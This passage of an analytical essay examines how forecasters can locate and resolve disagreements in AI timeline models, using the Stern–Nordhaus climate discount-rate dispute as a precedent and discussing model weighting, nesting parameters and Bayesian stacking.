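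They estimate the actual gain from the fourfold uplift that Anthropic employees reported. Anthropic's Claude models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the uplift was close to nothing, and a fourfold gain over 16 points averages 9% a point. Meeting the threshold over that period would have required nearly a twelvefold uplift. The true figure should be lower than 9%, because the employees probably overestimate their uplift and faster coding speeds up only part of the research. But an average over 16 points would not show a recent rise, and the authors think the gain per point has been increasing.

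The estimate of the return to research is probably the weakest step. It uses the ratio of two growth rates, a shortcut that was off by a factor of three for Stockfish. If it is equally wrong here, the threshold is about 45% instead of 15%. Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold recently, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had risen 100-fold in six months.

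An advantage of this approach is that its most uncertain number describes the present. A company could give some of its researchers a slightly better model than others and measure the difference, without anyone having to agree on a formula for combining compute and labour. The result might not hold for long, though. If AI improves only one of two necessary steps in training, the other eventually takes up almost all the compute, and further gains in the first stop mattering.

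### Four kinds of input

Evidence can do more to resolve disputes about some inputs to timeline models than about others. Some inputs can be measured now, some would need a costly experiment, some will become observable only near the milestone being forecast, and some depend on a definition.

The yearly gain from better algorithms can be measured now, but current estimates differ widely. Cunningham and colleagues collected most of the estimates in the table, and they attribute the highest to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. For each estimate, the last column shows how much each additional index point would have to raise research productivity if the estimate were right and their other inputs stayed the same.

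| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain | OOMs a year | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training stage, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.18 | 42% |
| Main training stage, largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.40 | 18% |
| Main training stage, average | 3-fold | 0.48 | 15% |
| All stages | 3.5-fold | 0.54 | 13% |
| All stages, highest estimate | 10-fold | 1.00 | 7% |

AI progress probably isn't self-accelerating yet, even though the highest estimate puts the threshold below the 9% that Cunningham and colleagues calculated. Training compute has also been growing four- to fivefold a year, so with that estimate effective compute would be growing about 45-fold a year in total, while the index has been rising by only about 15 points a year. This implies that each improvement in software adds less capability, and moving that slider as well puts the threshold back at about 12%.

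The estimates differ partly because they measure different things and partly because outsiders have had little reliable information about training compute since 2024. AI companies could narrow the range by publishing data they already have, including how they divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and running AI.

To measure how well labour replaces compute, a company could test a team with ten times as much labour for the same compute, but some of its researchers would have to work inefficiently for months. The result would narrow the range for *p* without fully settling what happens at 900 times as much.

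The training requirement can be observed only near the milestone. Until then, each large training run that falls short rules out some low requirements but provides little evidence of how high the true one is. Kokotajlo and Cotra could agree about every run before the milestone and still disagree about how likely each of the remaining requirements is.

Estimates of *r* depend on how a doubling of software is defined. Erdil and colleagues count a doubling when training needs half the compute. Davidson and Houlden count one when the improvement is as useful as running twice as many AI researchers, and they estimate that each doubling of training efficiency is worth two of those. An *r* of 1.4 by the first definition is therefore 2.8 by the second, before any other adjustment. Experiments can help convert one definition into the other, but they can't show which is right. People who disagree about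 *r* should first check whether they are using the same definition, because checking is easy. Agreeing on definitions would not resolve a dispute over a parameter that rests on values, such as the discount rate in climate economics.

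## The discount rate in climate economics

In late 2006 the British government released the Stern Review, a report on the economics of climate change led by the economist Nicholas Stern. Earlier studies had put the cost of unchecked climate change at around 1% of future GDP. Stern put it at at least 5% and possibly 20%, and he called for immediate, deep cuts in emissions. Within weeks, other economists had traced much of the difference to the discount rate, the yearly rate at which an analyst marks down future costs and benefits. Economists have never fully agreed on what that rate should be.

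### The equation behind the rate

Economists estimate the cost of climate change with integrated assessment models, from which GATE descends. In such a model, the economy produces emissions, the emissions warm the planet, and the warming reduces what people can consume. The model can calculate the social cost of carbon, which is the present value of all future harm from one more ton of carbon dioxide. It can also search for the emission cuts that produce the most welfare over time. Stern used a model called PAGE, and his best-known critic, William Nordhaus, had built another called DICE.

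Most of the harm will fall on people who live decades or centuries from now, so the result depends heavily on how the model compares their losses with costs today. The usual starting point is the Ramsey rule:

> discount rate = δ + η × *g*

Here *g* is the yearly growth rate of consumption per person. The elasticity of marginal utility, η, measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Someone twice as rich gets half as much benefit from an extra dollar if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2. So when consumption grows by *g* a year, the benefit of an extra dollar falls by about η × *g* a year. The remaining term, δ, is pure time preference, the rate at which the analyst discounts people's welfare only because it comes later.

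*An Even Sterner Review* (Sterner and Persson, 2008) lists the inputs Stern used. Nordhaus's δ and η come from his 2007 review of Stern's report, and his growth rate here is the one that gives his long-term discount rate of 4.5%.

| | Stern | Nordhaus |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (δ) | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Elasticity of marginal utility (η) | 1 | 2 |
| Consumption growth (*g*) | 1.3% | 1.5% |
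| Discount rate | 1.4% | 4.5% |
| Value today of a $1,000 loss in 100 years | $249 | $12 |

At Stern's rate, it is worth spending up to $249 now to prevent the loss. At Nordhaus's rate, it is worth spending $12.

Stern set δ above zero only because future generations might not exist. His yearly risk of 0.1% amounts to nearly a 10% chance of extinction within a century. He otherwise gave a person's welfare the same weight whenever that person lives.

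Time preference accounts for 1.4 of the 3.1 percentage points between the two rates. The elasticity accounts for another 1.4 points and growth for 0.3, averaged over the possible orders of swapping the inputs, since the order affects the split. The moral disagreement about how much future people count therefore accounts for less than half of the gap, and the difference in economic growth forecasts accounts for about a tenth.

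### Stern's inputs in Nordhaus's model

Tol and Yohe (2006) blamed Stern's high damage estimates on the very low discount rate, on counting risk twice, and on assuming that societies would remain equally vulnerable to climate change for more than two centuries. They attributed the last two to substandard analysis but conceded that the discount rate was open to debate.

Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, went further and argued that Stern's recommendations depended decisively on a near-zero discount rate. To test this, he put Stern's discounting into DICE and left the rest of the model alone. The version he published in 2007 reports the carbon price that would be best for 2015 in three runs:

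| Run | δ | η | Carbon price (per ton of carbon) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus's own inputs | 1.5% | 2 | $35 |
| Stern's discounting | 0.1% | 1 | $360 |
| Stern's time preference, with the elasticity raised to match market returns | 0.1% | about 3 | $36 |

(A ton of carbon makes 3.67 tons of carbon dioxide, so these prices are about $10, $98 and $10 per ton of carbon dioxide.)

Changing only the discounting raised the carbon price tenfold. In the third run, low time preference wasn't enough to produce Stern's result. Someone can give future people the same weight as present people and still recommend Nordhaus's modest carbon price if they expect those people to be much richer and think a dollar means much less to the rich.

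This is a good example of using a shared model to locate a disagreement. Comparing PAGE's results with those of DICE could not have located it, because the models differ in other ways too. The runs show what Stern's discounting does in Nordhaus's model. They don't prove that discounting was the only reason for his high numbers, and the two errors that Tol and Yohe alleged were elsewhere in his analysis. But even economists who sympathised with Stern accepted the main diagnosis. Sterner and Persson had no strong objection to his discounting, and they agreed that it was one of the most important reasons for his results.

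### Why market data don't fix the two parameters

Nordhaus chose δ and η so that the discount rate would match the returns people earn on investments. Given the return and the growth rate, the Ramsey rule is one equation with two unknowns, so many pairs of values satisfy it. Each pair in the table below gives a discount rate of 4.5% when consumption grows by 1.5% a year. The pairs give different rates if climate change or some other disaster makes consumption shrink by 1% a year, which after a century would leave people with about 37% of what they consume today.

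| δ | η | Discount rate if consumption shrinks | Value today of a $1,000 loss in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1 | 2.0% | $138 |
| 1.5% | 2 | −0.5% | $1,650 |
| 0.1% | 2.93 | −2.8% | $17,700 |

Three analysts using these pairs would place the same value on any loss in a prosperous future, but their values for a loss in a poor one would differ by a factor of more than 100. Observations from years of fast and slow growth might help to separate the parameters, but η can describe people's aversion to risk, to inequality between rich and poor, or to differences between generations. Someone's choice of investments may be a poor guide to their views on inequality or on differences between generations.

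Sterner and Persson illustrate what a high elasticity implies. If one person is 100 times as rich as another, an extra dollar does the poorer person 100 times as much good when η is 1, 10,000 times as much when η is 2, and about a million times as much at the elasticity of about 3 in Nordhaus's last run. An analyst who believed this would favour enormous transfers to poor countries, at least before considering the practical difficulties. Most cost-benefit analyses instead value a dollar equally whoever receives it, which amounts to setting η at zero. Sterner and Persson object to economists who apply a high elasticity only when it reduces what present generations owe future ones. To be consistent, those economists would also have to give extra weight to climate damage suffered by the poor, which could raise the damages by 25–50%, according to Stern's report.

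Even an economist who rejects ethical judgments altogether and wants only to copy the market has to choose which return to match, and the choice isn't obvious. *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) cites global averages after inflation, for 1900 to 2016, of 0.8% on short-term government bills and 1.8% on government bonds. Since 2000 the averages have been −0.5% and 4.8%. Riskier investments tend to return more, partly to compensate for the risk.

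### Describing behaviour or judging it

The case for using market returns, which economists call the descriptive approach, is about opportunity cost. If a government can invest in a climate project that returns 2% a year or in something else that returns 4.5%, choosing the climate project leaves future people with less. Nordhaus also thought that economists who chose a rate on ethical grounds were imposing their own values, and he accused Stern's side of "stoking the dying embers of the British Empire".

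The opposing, normative approach treats the rate as an ethical judgment about what one generation owes another. Sterner and Persson argue that market behaviour can inform this judgment but can't replace it. People choosing how much to save for their own retirement are not deciding how much damage to impose on people in 2150. Frank Ramsey and other prominent economists thought it wrong to discount welfare merely because it comes later, even though people do so in their own lives.

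Both arguments have some force, but they concern different questions. The opportunity-cost argument is strong if the government would invest the money elsewhere and pass on the proceeds. If people today would spend it instead, the return on the alternative investment is irrelevant to the people who suffer the damage. The ethical argument is a reason for δ to be low, but it has no bearing on how rich future people will be.

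In 2014, to find out how the profession was divided, Drupp and colleagues wrote to 627 economists who had published on discounting. They asked each economist for the inputs to the Ramsey rule and, separately, for the long-term discount rate that an international organisation should use. They got usable answers from 197, most of whom gave numbers.

| | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (δ) | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0 to 8% |
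| Elasticity (η) | 1 | 1.35 | 0 to 5 |
| Growth per person (*g*) | 1.6% | 1.7% | −2 to 5% |
| Recommended discount rate | 2% | 2.3% | 0 to 10% |

The most common answer for δ was zero, and 38% of the experts put it between zero and 0.1%, close to Stern's value. On average, the experts gave ethical considerations a weight of 62% and forecasts of market returns a weight of 38%, and 80% said that both mattered. An economist who relied entirely on market returns would, on average, recommend a rate about two percentage points higher than one who relied entirely on ethics.

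The experts also gave the lowest and highest rates they would be comfortable recommending. More than three-quarters could accept 2%, and 92% could accept some rate between 1% and 3%. Stern's rate of 1.4% was acceptable to 58% of the experts, and Nordhaus's rate of 4.5% to 31%. The experts agreed much more than the public argument suggested, but there was still room for large differences in policy, since a $1,000 loss in 100 years is worth $370 today at 1% and $52 at 3%.

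The survey also compared the discount rate each expert recommended with the rate the Ramsey rule gives for that expert's inputs. The two rates differed for most experts and matched for only 36. The median rate was 3% under the rule and 2% in the recommendations. A $1,000 loss in 100 years has a present value of $52 at 3% and $138 at 2%.

Some experts had recommended less than the rule implied because future growth is uncertain and society should save more as a precaution. There is a standard correction for this:

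> discount rate = δ + η × *g* − ½ × η × (η + 1) × σ²

where σ measures how much growth varies from year to year. With an elasticity of 2 and a typical σ of 3.6%, the correction is only about 0.4 percentage points. Among the 97 experts whose recommendations were below the rule's result, the median σ needed to explain the difference was 10%. Others mentioned environmental scarcity, and these experts recommended rates almost a full point lower than the rest. Some who recommended more than the rule implied cited the opportunity cost of public money. Economists had argued about the inputs to the rule for years, so it is surprising how few of them relied on it.

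### Catastrophes and uncertain rates

Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, was sceptical of Stern's low rate but thought the right rate was much less certain than economists usually assumed. This uncertainty favours a lower rate. In an earlier survey, he had averaged the discounted values that different economists' rates implied, rather than the rates themselves.

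Suppose someone thinks Stern's rate and Nordhaus's are equally likely to be right. A $1,000 loss in 100 years is worth $249 today at Stern's rate and $12 at Nordhaus's, so its average value is about $131. A single rate of about 2.1% would give the same value, and that is well below the 2.95% midpoint of the two rates. For a loss in 300 years, the equivalent single rate is 1.6%. The high rate makes distant losses almost worthless, so nearly all of the average value comes from the possibility that the low rate is right.

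Whether it makes sense to average experts' discount rates depends on why the experts disagree. Drupp and colleagues cite work by Freeman and Groom showing that the correct way to combine the rates depends on whether the differences come from uncertain forecasts or conflicting values. Someone who doesn't know how fast the economy will grow can reasonably average over the possibilities. But an average doesn't settle whether Stern or Nordhaus is right about δ, and neither has any reason to give the other's ethical views equal weight.

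Weitzman's more influential argument was about the small chance of a catastrophe. He thought the probability distribution for climate damage might have a fat tail, meaning the probability of an outcome falls slowly as the outcome gets worse. If each step up in severity is half as likely as the one before but does ten times as much harm, it adds five times as much to the expected loss, and the total depends on where the modeller stops counting. An economist who uses Nordhaus's discount rate could therefore favour drastic cuts in emissions as insurance. Sterner and Persson agreed that this was a better reason for action than Stern's warnings about people who would probably be far richer than anyone today.

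### The same result by another route

Sterner and Persson themselves objected to the structure of the models, including PAGE and DICE, which treated environmental losses as if people could make up for them by consuming more of other things. Under that assumption, a household that loses access to clean water worth $1,000 is equally well off if it gets an extra $1,000 of gadgets. But if gadgets become plentiful while clean water doesn't, people will value the water more and more.

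How much more depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two, which *An Even Sterner Review* sets at 0.5. Suppose the supply of other goods grows by 1.5% a year while the environment stays the same. After a century, people have 4.4 times as many goods, and with an elasticity of 0.5 the relative price of the environment rises by the square of that, to about 20 times its present level. An environmental loss that would cost $1,000 today then costs almost $20,000. Discounting this at Nordhaus's 4.5% gives about $240, nearly the same as the $249 that Stern's rate gives for an ordinary $1,000 loss. (This assumes that environmental goods make up only a small part of what people consume.)

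Sterner and Persson added rising relative prices for environmental goods to DICE and reached conclusions similar to Stern's without his low discount rate. They argued that even stricter limits on emissions than he had considered could be justified. Nordhaus was right that the discount rate separated him from Stern, but other assumptions could also change the policy. Two people who agreed on the discount rate could still favor different carbon prices if one of them thought the models undervalued nature.

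Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, rejected the models most strongly. In *Climate Change Policy* (2013), he called them "close to useless as tools for policy analysis". He considered the discount rate arbitrary and the equations for climate damage baseless, and he complained that the models could not be used to assess catastrophes, the most important influence on the social cost of carbon. In a later article, he argued that replacing the unknown inputs with probability distributions would gain nothing. Distributions describe uncertainty about the numbers in an equation, so they help little when the equation itself is a guess.

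His criticism is much more damaging to the carbon prices than to Nordhaus's comparison. If the damage equation in DICE is wrong, it is wrong in all three runs, and $35 and $360 may both be bad recommendations. The runs still show that the choice of discounting could lead two users of DICE to recommend prices that differ tenfold, but they can't show that either price would be close to correct.

### How much of the spread comes from structure

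By 2020 economists had tried many changes to the models' equations, usually one or two at a time. *Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon* (Moore, Drupp and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,823 estimates of the social cost of carbon from 147 studies. The median was $39 per ton of carbon dioxide, and the mean was $132 because some estimates were very high.

They then divided the variation they could explain among its sources. Discounting was the largest, at 25%. Adding the elasticity of marginal utility and the parameters for climate damage raised the total to 35%, and most of the remainder came from the choice of model and its structure. One of the largest structural sources, at 13%, was whether warming slows economic growth permanently or only reduces output in the year the damage occurs. A comparison limited to discount rates and damage parameters would therefore miss most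 of the explained variation.

These percentages depend on which assumptions researchers chose to vary, so an assumption can matter greatly and still have a low percentage if few of them varied it. Tipping points in the climate system explain about 0% of the variation, but only about 2% of the published estimates include them. The fixed inputs in Cotra's spreadsheet had the same problem.

Moore and colleagues trained a statistical model on the published estimates and used it to predict the social cost of carbon with and without nine structural changes, including tipping points, permanent effects on growth, and Sterner and Persson's limited substitution. Adding all nine while holding other assumptions constant raised the mean from $186 to $367. Few published studies combine several of these changes, so there is little direct evidence for the higher figure.

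Moore and colleagues also surveyed the researchers who wrote the studies. On average, the 48 who answered in full put the mean published estimate at $60 and the true figure at $142. They attributed about two-thirds of the difference to structure missing from the models. Limited substitution alone accounted for $13, as much as time preference and the elasticity of marginal utility combined. The people who use these models most thus give estimates well above what the models typically produce, mainly for reasons that Stern and Nordhaus's argument about discounting would not have uncovered.

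### What the US government uses

Under Circular A-4, the US government's 2003 guide to analysing regulations, agencies use discount rates of 3% and 7%. At 7%, a $1,000 loss in 100 years is worth little more than $1 today. According to the National Law Review, when the Obama administration introduced an official social cost of carbon, it departed from the guide by rejecting that pair of rates and counting damage outside the United States.

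In 2023 the Biden administration revised the guide and lowered the main rate to 2%, the same as the median in the expert survey. Resources for the Future's *Circular A-4* attributes the changes to advances in research and to falling market interest rates, so by then the descriptive approach gave a rate closer to that of the ethical approach. Lowering the rate from 3% to 2% can by itself more than double the social cost of carbon. Chemnick (2025), in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*, gives the last Biden-era figure as $190 per ton.

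The agreement on 2% didn't last. The White House budget office withdrew the revised guide in February 2025 and brought back the 2003 version (*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, 2025). In April, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) also restored the 1992 version of a related guide to federal programmes.

In May the administration largely abandoned the calculation. Clark (2025), in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"*, told agencies not to put a dollar value on greenhouse gas emissions because the uncertainties were too great. The uncertainties he listed included the choice of discount rate, economic growth, population and whether emissions are changing the climate at all. He expected "few to none" cases in which an agency would still have to produce an estimate. For those cases, he told agencies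 to follow the 2003 guide as far as the law allows and normally count only damage within the United States.

Clark's complaint about false precision resembles Pindyck's, but Pindyck wanted a simpler way to design climate policy. An agency that leaves climate damage out of its calculations and gives it no weight elsewhere has in effect valued it at zero, a result that no discount rate in the expert survey would produce.

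### How far the precedent applies to AI timelines

Climate economists diagnosed their disagreement quickly because they shared an equation and Nordhaus could swap the inputs in a working model. Finding a discount rate that most experts could accept took much longer, and even then a change of government reversed official policy. Meanwhile, the argument about model structure grew as economists found ways to raise or lower the carbon price that were unrelated to discounting. For AI forecasters, this suggests that finding the crucial parameter is easier than agreeing on its value, and that they should keep looking for others after finding it.

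Unlike the choice of δ, AI forecasts come with dates. If no company has an Automated Coder by 2035, forecasters who expected one in 2028 will have to admit that they were wrong or explain why the forecast failed. No future event can show that δ should have been 0.1% instead of 1.5%. Future observations can correct the growth rate in the Ramsey rule, but that was the smallest part of the gap between Stern and Nordhaus.

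The inputs to AI timeline models are also mostly factual. Within six years, data showed that Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress was wrong. The discount rate in GATE is one exception, although there it helps predict how much people will invest and doesn't have to express a moral judgment.

A carbon price combines a forecast with a judgment about what people owe each other, whereas an AI timeline is only a forecast, so people with very different values can in principle agree on it. They may still disagree about what to do, such as how much present benefit to give up for a lower risk to future generations. A better timeline model wouldn't settle that disagreement, because it involves time preference.

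However, some factual questions take a long time to settle. By the time anyone can observe the training requirement, people will already have made most of the decisions that depended on the forecast.

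## Weights and switches for disputed model structure

When two forecasters reject each other's equations, comparing their inputs won't explain why their dates differ. They can still express their disagreement about structure as a number. They can run both sets of equations and weight the results, or write a more general equation with a parameter that makes it behave like either of theirs.

### A weight for each structure

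If each structure gives a probability that the milestone will arrive by year *t*, a mixture combines them:

> P(by *t*) = Σ *w*ᵢ × P(by *t* if structure *i* is right)

The weights *w*ᵢ are the forecaster's probabilities that each structure is right, and they add up to 1. Cotra combined her anchors this way.

Suppose structure A, in which AI speeds up its own development, gives a 70% chance of the milestone by 2035, and structure B, in which progress slows as chips and data run short, gives 10%. A forecaster who puts a weight of 0.8 on A and 0.2 on B gets 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 10% = 58%. One who puts 0.3 on A and 0.7 on B gets 28%. They agree about what each structure implies, so the 30-point gap comes entirely from their weights. It equals the difference in their weights on A (0.5) times the difference between the two structures' forecasts (60 points). If B gave 60%, the same weights would put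 the forecasters only 5 points apart.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four curves, each a different model structure, to METR's measurements. The table gives the average dates at which each curve reaches 50% time horizons of one month and 125 years.

| Curve | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
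| Quadratic (steadily accelerating) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

A forecaster who weights the power law and the quadratic equally expects a 125-year horizon around March 2030. The forecaster can't average dates if the S-curve gets any weight, because the S-curve has no date. The mixture formula still works, since the S-curve contributes a probability close to zero. If the S-curve has more than half the weight, the forecaster has no median date.

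### What evidence does to the weights

Suppose the two forecasters then observe something that had a 50% chance under A and a 10% chance under B. This multiplies each forecaster's odds on A by five. The first forecaster's odds go from 4:1 to 20:1, a weight of about 0.95, and the second's go from 3:7 to 15:7, a weight of about 0.68. If the observation doesn't change what each structure predicts for 2035, the forecasters' estimates become 67% and 51%, and the gap falls from 30 points to 16.

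The result depends on whether the event happens. If it doesn't, the weights on A fall to 0.69 and 0.19, and the forecasts fall to 51% and 22%. Both forecasters now expect a later date, but their forecasts are still about 30 points apart.

An event that is equally likely under two model structures does not change their weights, so forecasters can test the weights only if the structures predict different things soon enough to observe. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models and found that growth had begun to slow in June 2025. It also presented a model that multiplies two S-curves, one for the basic abilities of language models and one for the gains from training them to reason step by step. This second model's projections stay close to METR's exponential trend until about July 2026 and then level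 off, so new measurements before then could do little to shift anyone's weight between that model and the exponential trend.

The plain S-curve's squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues admit this comparison is unfair, because they chose their curve to minimise that error, while METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon. They wanted to show that a plateau was plausible and accepted that data alone couldn't rule out either view. Horizons were still growing quickly in April 2026, which counts against the plain S-curve.

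The measurements also have to be precise enough to tell the curves apart. METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. The ends of that interval are about three and a half doublings apart, or 14 months of progress at one doubling every four months. Earlier intervals were narrower, but METR is running short of tasks long enough to challenge the newest models. If it stops measuring horizons by 2027, as Kokotajlo feared, it may be impossible to tell whether they are growing exponentially or faster than exponentially.

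### What a weight leaves unexplained

If structure A gives a forecast of 70% and the other structure gives 10%, any forecast between the two corresponds to some weight on A. Someone who starts with 58% can calculate the weight that produces it, (58 − 10) / 60 = 0.8, and enter that. The mixture will then reproduce their forecast, but this is no evidence that they thought about the two structures.

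Applying the same weight to several dates is a better test. If A gives 90% by 2045 and B gives 40%, a weight of 0.8 on A implies 80%. A forecaster who says 58% for 2035 but only 65% for 2045 must be relying on something besides these two structures.

Even a consistent weight doesn't show why someone chose it. Two people may both put 0.8 on superexponential growth, one because they know of a mechanism that should speed up growth, and the other because they accept the AI Futures Project's argument that an exponential trend can never reach AI that outperforms people at tasks of any length. The mechanism might be a reason to expect an earlier date, but the argument assumes that such AI will arrive, so it can't be evidence that it will arrive soon.

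### One equation that contains both

In the AI Futures Model, *d* is a nesting parameter that sets how long each doubling of the time horizon takes relative to the last. Horizon growth is superexponential if *d* is below 1, exponential if it is exactly 1 and slower than exponential if it is above 1. According to *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon*, raising *d* from the default of 0.92 to 1 moves the model's date for superintelligence from July 2034 to some time after 2045.

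Statisticians often prefer nesting, which means building one larger model that includes the separate models as special cases. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, would ideally do this too, but they use weights because building the larger model can take a lot of work.

A nested parameter can also be estimated from data, which in principle helps to choose between structures. The power law in the table above contains exponential growth as a special case, and the fitted curve was faster than exponential. This is weak evidence because the plain exponential fitted about equally well. A commenter from METR also guessed that with measurements going back to 2019, the best fits would be the exponential and a power law only slightly faster.

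Setting *d* halfway between two structures gives a different forecast from giving each structure half the weight. With the AI 2027 supplement's inputs, going from a horizon of 15 minutes to one of 10 work-years takes 37 months if *d* is 0.9 and 73 months if it is 1. Someone who gives each structure half the weight should expect either 37 or 73 months, with equal probability. If their only option is a slider and they set it to 0.95, they get 51 months, which neither structure predicts.

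The parameter is also limited to the curves its equation can produce. Even when *d* is above 1 and each doubling takes longer than the last, the horizon still grows without limit, so no value of *d* gives the plateau that Ge and colleagues consider plausible.

### Inputs that change meaning with the switch

In a footnote to the AI Futures Project's December post, Kokotajlo explains why switching to exponential growth made him doubt his required time horizon. He thinks a horizon of X naturally means that a company is better off using the AI for coding tasks much shorter than X and hiring a human for tasks much longer than X. If horizons in this sense grow exponentially forever, there will always be tasks long enough that humans are better at them. Anyone who sets *d* to 1 and still expects AI to surpass people at every length needs to define the horizon differently, which changes what the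 required horizon measures.

Kokotajlo mentions an alternative in which the horizon grows exponentially until it jumps to infinity, and the forecaster spreads probability over the date of the jump. This position is coherent, but users can't express it by changing *d*.

*AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* argues that the switch asks one question about two abilities. METR's longer tasks are harder, and they also have more steps. An AI that fails because it isn't clever enough might one day become clever enough for every task people can do, which would make its horizon infinite. An AI that fails because it occasionally makes a fatal slip is in a different position. If each step has a probability ε of an error it can't recover from, its chance of finishing *n* steps is (1 − ε)ⁿ, and the longest task it completes 80% of the time has

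> *n* = ln 0.8 / ln(1 − ε) ≈ 0.22 / ε

steps. An error rate of 1% allows about 22 steps, and 0.5% allows about 44. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, but only a rate of exactly zero makes it infinite.

A steady fall in the error rate gives ordinary exponential growth if slips are the bottleneck. If difficulty is the bottleneck, growth should at some point become superexponential, until slips become the limit. No single value of *d* can represent this view. The argument is weaker under METR's definition of an infinite horizon, which only requires success on tasks that people can do, and people don't do infinitely long tasks. But it is still one reason two users who agree about how AI fails might set the switch differently.

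### Mixing the anchors or multiplying them

David Roodman, who reviewed Cotra's report in April 2020, objected to how she combined her anchors. In principle they all measure the training requirement, but they contradict one another, and a mixture keeps every contradiction. Bayesian statistics combines several uncertain measurements of one quantity by multiplying their probability distributions and rescaling the result to add up to 1, which favours values that all the measurements allow.

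The choice makes a large difference. The table combines two hypothetical distributions centred on 10^31 and 10^38 FLOP, the medians of Cotra's short-horizon and long-horizon anchors, each with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. The last two rows follow a suggestion from a reader of Roodman's review that the right combination might be the lower or the higher of two thresholds.

| Method | Appropriate if | Median (FLOP) | Chance of 10^33 to 10^36 |
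|---|---|---|---|
| Mix equally | only one of them is right | 10^34.5 | 15% |
| Multiply | both independently measure the same quantity | 10^34.5 | 71% |
| Take the lower | either route is enough | 10^31 | 15% |
| Take the higher | the AI needs both | 10^38 | 15% |

Mixing and multiplying the two anchors' distributions give the same median, but multiplying puts most of the probability between the anchors, where each distribution alone puts little. Roodman called this weird and explained that the combined distribution centres on the least unlikely value.

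Other readers replied that Cotra's anchors are rival hypotheses. She was estimating the chance that the first transformative model would need short-horizon training, the chance that it would need long-horizon training, and so on. Those can't both be true of the same model, so multiplying the anchors' distributions makes no sense. The reply is right about the neural network anchors, which differ mainly in the horizon length they assume. Multiplying their distributions can favor values in between that none of the hypotheses supports.

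Roodman mainly wanted forecasters to look for the least implausible way to reconcile the anchors, rather than multiply mechanically. He ended up favouring a single framework that in effect replaced Cotra's weights with two nested levels of training. One level trains an individual network, much as an animal learns during its life. The other searches for better designs, as evolution and AI researchers do.

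His objection is stronger against the AI Futures Project's August 2026 forecasts. The project's three anchors all estimate the same requirement, so all of them could be roughly right, yet the project mixes their distributions. Mixing three identical distributions gives the same distribution, so agreement between the methods adds no confidence. Multiplying them instead would make the result about 40% narrower if they were normal and independent. Kokotajlo narrowed the result slightly by hand, which was a sensible compromise because all three anchors rest on his own guesses and the project admits that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

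### When no listed structure is right

Updating the weights as in the example with A and B is called Bayesian model averaging. The method assumes that one of the listed models is true. Nobody believes this about timeline models, all of which leave out a great deal. According to *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking* (2024), software for the method typically makes the same assumption and gives every model equal weight at the start.

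Yao and colleagues point out that if the true model is missing, the weights eventually concentrate on the listed model closest to it. Suppose one structure gives each new AI system a 40% chance of passing some test, another gives it 70%, and the true rate is 50%. After 50 passes in 100 attempts, the evidence favours the 40% structure by about 800 to 1, which leaves the forecaster almost certain of a wrong structure.

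To fix this, they recommend stacking, which leaves out one observation at a time, fits the models to the rest, and chooses the weights whose combined model best predicts the omitted observations. The method doesn't try to determine which model is true. Here it would give two-thirds of the weight to the 40% structure and one-third to the other, for a combined prediction of 50%.

Stacking works well when there are plenty of outcomes to predict. A timeline forecaster has data on only a few dozen AI models, and transformative AI hasn't arrived yet. Curves that predict the next AI model equally well can give arrival dates that are years apart, so stacking gives little guidance about which curve to trust. The weights also aren't probabilities that each structure is right, so two people who disagree about the weights might still agree about which structure is most likely.

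Another drawback of ordinary Bayesian weights is that they depend on how wide a range each model allows for its parameters. In an example from Yao and colleagues, making an already wide range ten times wider hardly changes a model's fit but cuts its weight by a factor of about ten. A forecaster who admits to knowing less about how quickly growth accelerates could therefore lower the calculated weight on acceleration without any new evidence against it.

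According to *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017), the main objection to averaging in this situation is that it seems illogical to give a model a probability of being true while knowing that it isn't. The usual defence is that a combination can approximate models outside the list, but this is true only within limits. A mixture of A and B always gives a probability between 10% and 70% by 2035, so no weights can represent someone whose own view of AI progress implies 2%.

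Forecasters can reserve some weight for structures they haven't thought of. Cotra's 10% reserve for higher requirements could only make the date later. A more neutral reserve is hard to use. If the forecaster at 58% sets aside 20% for unknown structures and keeps the ratio between A and B, the forecast could be anywhere from 46% to 66%, depending on what the unknown structures would predict. The forecaster also can't use evidence to decide how large the reserve should be, because an unspecified structure doesn't make any observation more or less likely.

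## Views of AI progress that compute-based models cannot represent

A compute-based model will return almost any date if the user enters a suitable training requirement. For example, someone might think current methods can never reach human-level AI, but expect it in 50 years by another route. If effective compute is 10^27 FLOP and grows by half an order of magnitude a year, a requirement of 10^52 FLOP gives that person's date, because the 25 missing orders of magnitude take 50 years.

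If growth rises to 0.6 OOM a year, this person's wait falls by more than eight years, although they don't think compute is the obstacle. Forecaster A from the first example does think compute is the obstacle, but A's wait falls by just three years, from 18 to 15, because A has only 9 OOMs to cover. A larger requirement makes the date more sensitive to growth, so the model makes this person's forecast depend on compute more than A's does, even though this person thinks compute matters less.

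A model can match someone's forecast date without representing their view. A better check is whether a given piece of news would move the model's date in the same way as it would move the person's own.

### A method nobody has found yet

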